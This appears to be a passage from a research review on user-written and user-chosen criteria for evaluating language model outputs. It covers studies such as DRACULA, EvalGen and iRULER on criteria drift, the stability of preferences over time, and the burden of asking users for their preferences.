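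Only a third study, with six volunteers, covered the whole process of writing a rubric, applying it and revising it. The volunteers made 1.9 rounds of revision on average. One of them noticed only when applying the rubric to a real text that the system was correcting grammar under the criterion "Organization". The participant then narrowed the criterion to structure alone, so that a well-ordered draft could no longer lose points on it for clumsy grammar.

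### Choosing what a research agent should do

Someone who can't write a criterion may still recognise a good one. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had 19 computer scientists choose from proposals rather than write their own. Over five weeks, each picked 50 research questions that users of an existing tool had asked. For each question, a language model proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining concepts with analogies. The participant ticked the ones they wanted, and a research agent wrote a report that followed those choices.

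The study collected 8,103 of these choices. An action is easy to convert into a criterion, such as "the report has a section on datasets".

Participants accepted 79.8% of proposals to summarise key points and 77.4% of proposals to compare methods or papers, so a shared rubric could reasonably reward both. They accepted only 48.6% of proposals to make connections with other fields.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-5 could predict the choices. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for accepted and rejected actions. Random guessing scores 0.50, and the standard errors are about 0.02.

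| What GPT-5 received | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 choices drawn from all users | 0.61 |
| Five rules written by the user | 0.60 |
| Five rules inferred from the user's past choices | 0.63 |
| Ten of the user's past choices, picked at random | 0.63 |
| All of the user's past choices | 0.68 |

People's own rules were no more useful than a mixture of everyone's choices, even though they wrote the rules after using the system. For example, one rule required introductions to follow the structure of an academic paper, but that doesn't determine whether to include benchmarks. Ten ticked or unticked boxes were at least as informative as the five rules and probably took less effort, though a longer rubric might do better.

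Participants also explained their rejections, and many of the reasons depended on goals that the question didn't reveal. In 397 cases, the action narrowed the search too much. One participant wrote, "I would like to keep the search broad". In 294 cases, the action focused on the wrong aspect of the right topic, as when someone rejected a comparison of benchmarks because they wanted to know how to implement a method. Another 261 actions went beyond what the person needed. A model could have avoided some other rejections, such as the 326 for actions on irrelevant topics, by reading the question more carefully.

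In a follow-up, 18 of the participants wrote ten new questions each, and GPT-4.1 proposed actions using different information about them. Participants accepted 85.7% of the proposals based on their past choices and 81.7% of those based on the question alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They accepted only 74.1% of the proposals based on their own written rules, fewer than when GPT-4.1 used no information about them. Past choices were still useful because they led to different proposals, only 12.1% of which overlapped with those based on the question alone.

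### Criteria that change as people see outputs

The term "criteria drift" comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The model's task was to extract well-known names from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their marks.

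Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted their existing ones. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs fell short, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. One participant gave some outputs bad marks only to be consistent with earlier marks, so even a consistent set of grades may not reflect what a person currently thinks.

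A later version of a criterion isn't always better. Requiring most names to be proper nouns may be a sensible correction, or the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes. Training a policy with a reward based on the relaxed criterion would do less to correct those mistakes.

The same words can also mean different things to different people. All the participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" completely, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the "#" character, which suited only the second participant.

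Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. But participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes, which is too short to test this. Later studies asked people again after days, weeks or months.

Balepur and colleagues had 18 participants repeat their choices for four questions after five months. Treating the new choices as predictions of the old ones gives a score of 0.67, about the same as GPT-5's 0.66 on those questions. Individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95, so some people's preferences were much more stable than others'.

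The participants' explanations show that some changes were deliberate. One person had wanted a report on fall detection to begin with definitions because they suited its audience. Five months later, the same person was choosing for themselves as the reader, and rejected the definitions because they already knew what a fall was.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 scientists rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their overall ratings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical ratings. The average rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but this could be chance. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is clearer than the evidence that they moved in one direction.

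The researchers also estimated how much each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, contributed to the overall ratings, and found no significant change in these weights. This suggests that people's priorities may be more stable than their judgments of a particular text. However, the weights were group averages, so opposite changes in different people could have cancelled out.

People can also change their verdict without changing the criterion. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with chatbots. It prompted them again when a related email suggested they might have acted on the advice. They rated 71 conversations both times, 44 hours apart on average. Their trust rating changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 of them.

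Relying on ChatGPT, one participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer applied. This person presumably wanted accurate information all along but couldn't tell at first that the answer was wrong. Checking the facts might have helped where writing a better criterion would not have.

These results mean that a user-specific rubric can be incomplete or out of date even if the user wrote it. A rubric written before the user has seen any responses will probably miss faults they haven't yet encountered. A rubric inferred from past choices may reflect a goal the user has since dropped. It would be safer to store lasting preferences separately and ask about the audience and purpose of each new task.

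### The cost of asking

Asking people to choose and revise their own criteria takes time and effort. One of the six volunteers who used all of *iRULER* found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay together, and said it "felt like my brain was splitting in two". Another felt burdened by switching between the roles of teacher and editor.

The way people are asked about their preferences makes a large difference to the effort required. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared three ways of learning how people want an assistive robot to behave. A questionnaire took about four minutes, and feedback in ordinary language took about six. Comparing options in pairs tired participants badly, and they had completed only about 41 comparisons when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. Pairwise comparisons are the standard data for reward models, but they are a demanding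 way to learn one person's preferences.

A little human input can still help. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic method on descriptions of Amazon products. Using criteria that a person had approved and 16 graded outputs, EvalGen produced four checks that caught 73% of the bad descriptions. The automatic method had the grades for all 100 outputs, but its nine checks caught only 49%. Each set also rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On a medical task, EvalGen used three checks instead of the automatic method's five, but it didn't catch more errors.

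An assistant that asks questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 180 people using an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half received recommendations straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

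People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They accepted errors more often in parts of the decision that a question had covered. The recommendations they received also fit their preferences better, so the questions alone may not explain the difference. Still, a user who has just specified some criteria may wrongly assume that the response meets all the others.

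These studies provide little evidence about how many questions people would accept in ordinary use. Gebreegziabher and colleagues prompted participants for two weeks, but they paid the participants and gave bonuses for regular check-ins.

Having models revise the criteria avoids this burden, but it doesn't reliably bring the rubric closer to what people want. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote criteria on which five judges had disagreed, without human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other but not more with people. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) adds that a rubric can take on a model family's standards when a model from that family revises it. This is also a risk in *iRULER*, where the same model suggests the changes and scores the result.

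### From users' criteria to a trained model

None of these studies trained a policy on the criteria that users wrote or chose, but Zhang and colleagues did fit an automatic evaluator to the scientists' first ratings and use it to select new AI-generated ideas. The scientists rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the first, which alone would have suggested that the evaluator helped. But they also raised their ratings of the idea that was repeated unchanged by 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted each scientist's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

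A user can edit a criterion in a minute, but a policy trained on the old version will continue to reflect it until someone retrains the policy. Developers can avoid this delay by using the current criteria to revise responses, as PREFINE does.

The participants may also be unusually good at stating what they want, because most of those who wrote or revised criteria were students, software practitioners or researchers, who regularly judge texts or outputs. The *iRULER* experiments measured results within a single session, so they can't show whether a rubric still suited its author a week later. No policy was trained on these rubrics, so we don't know whether users would like the responses that score highest on their own criteria.
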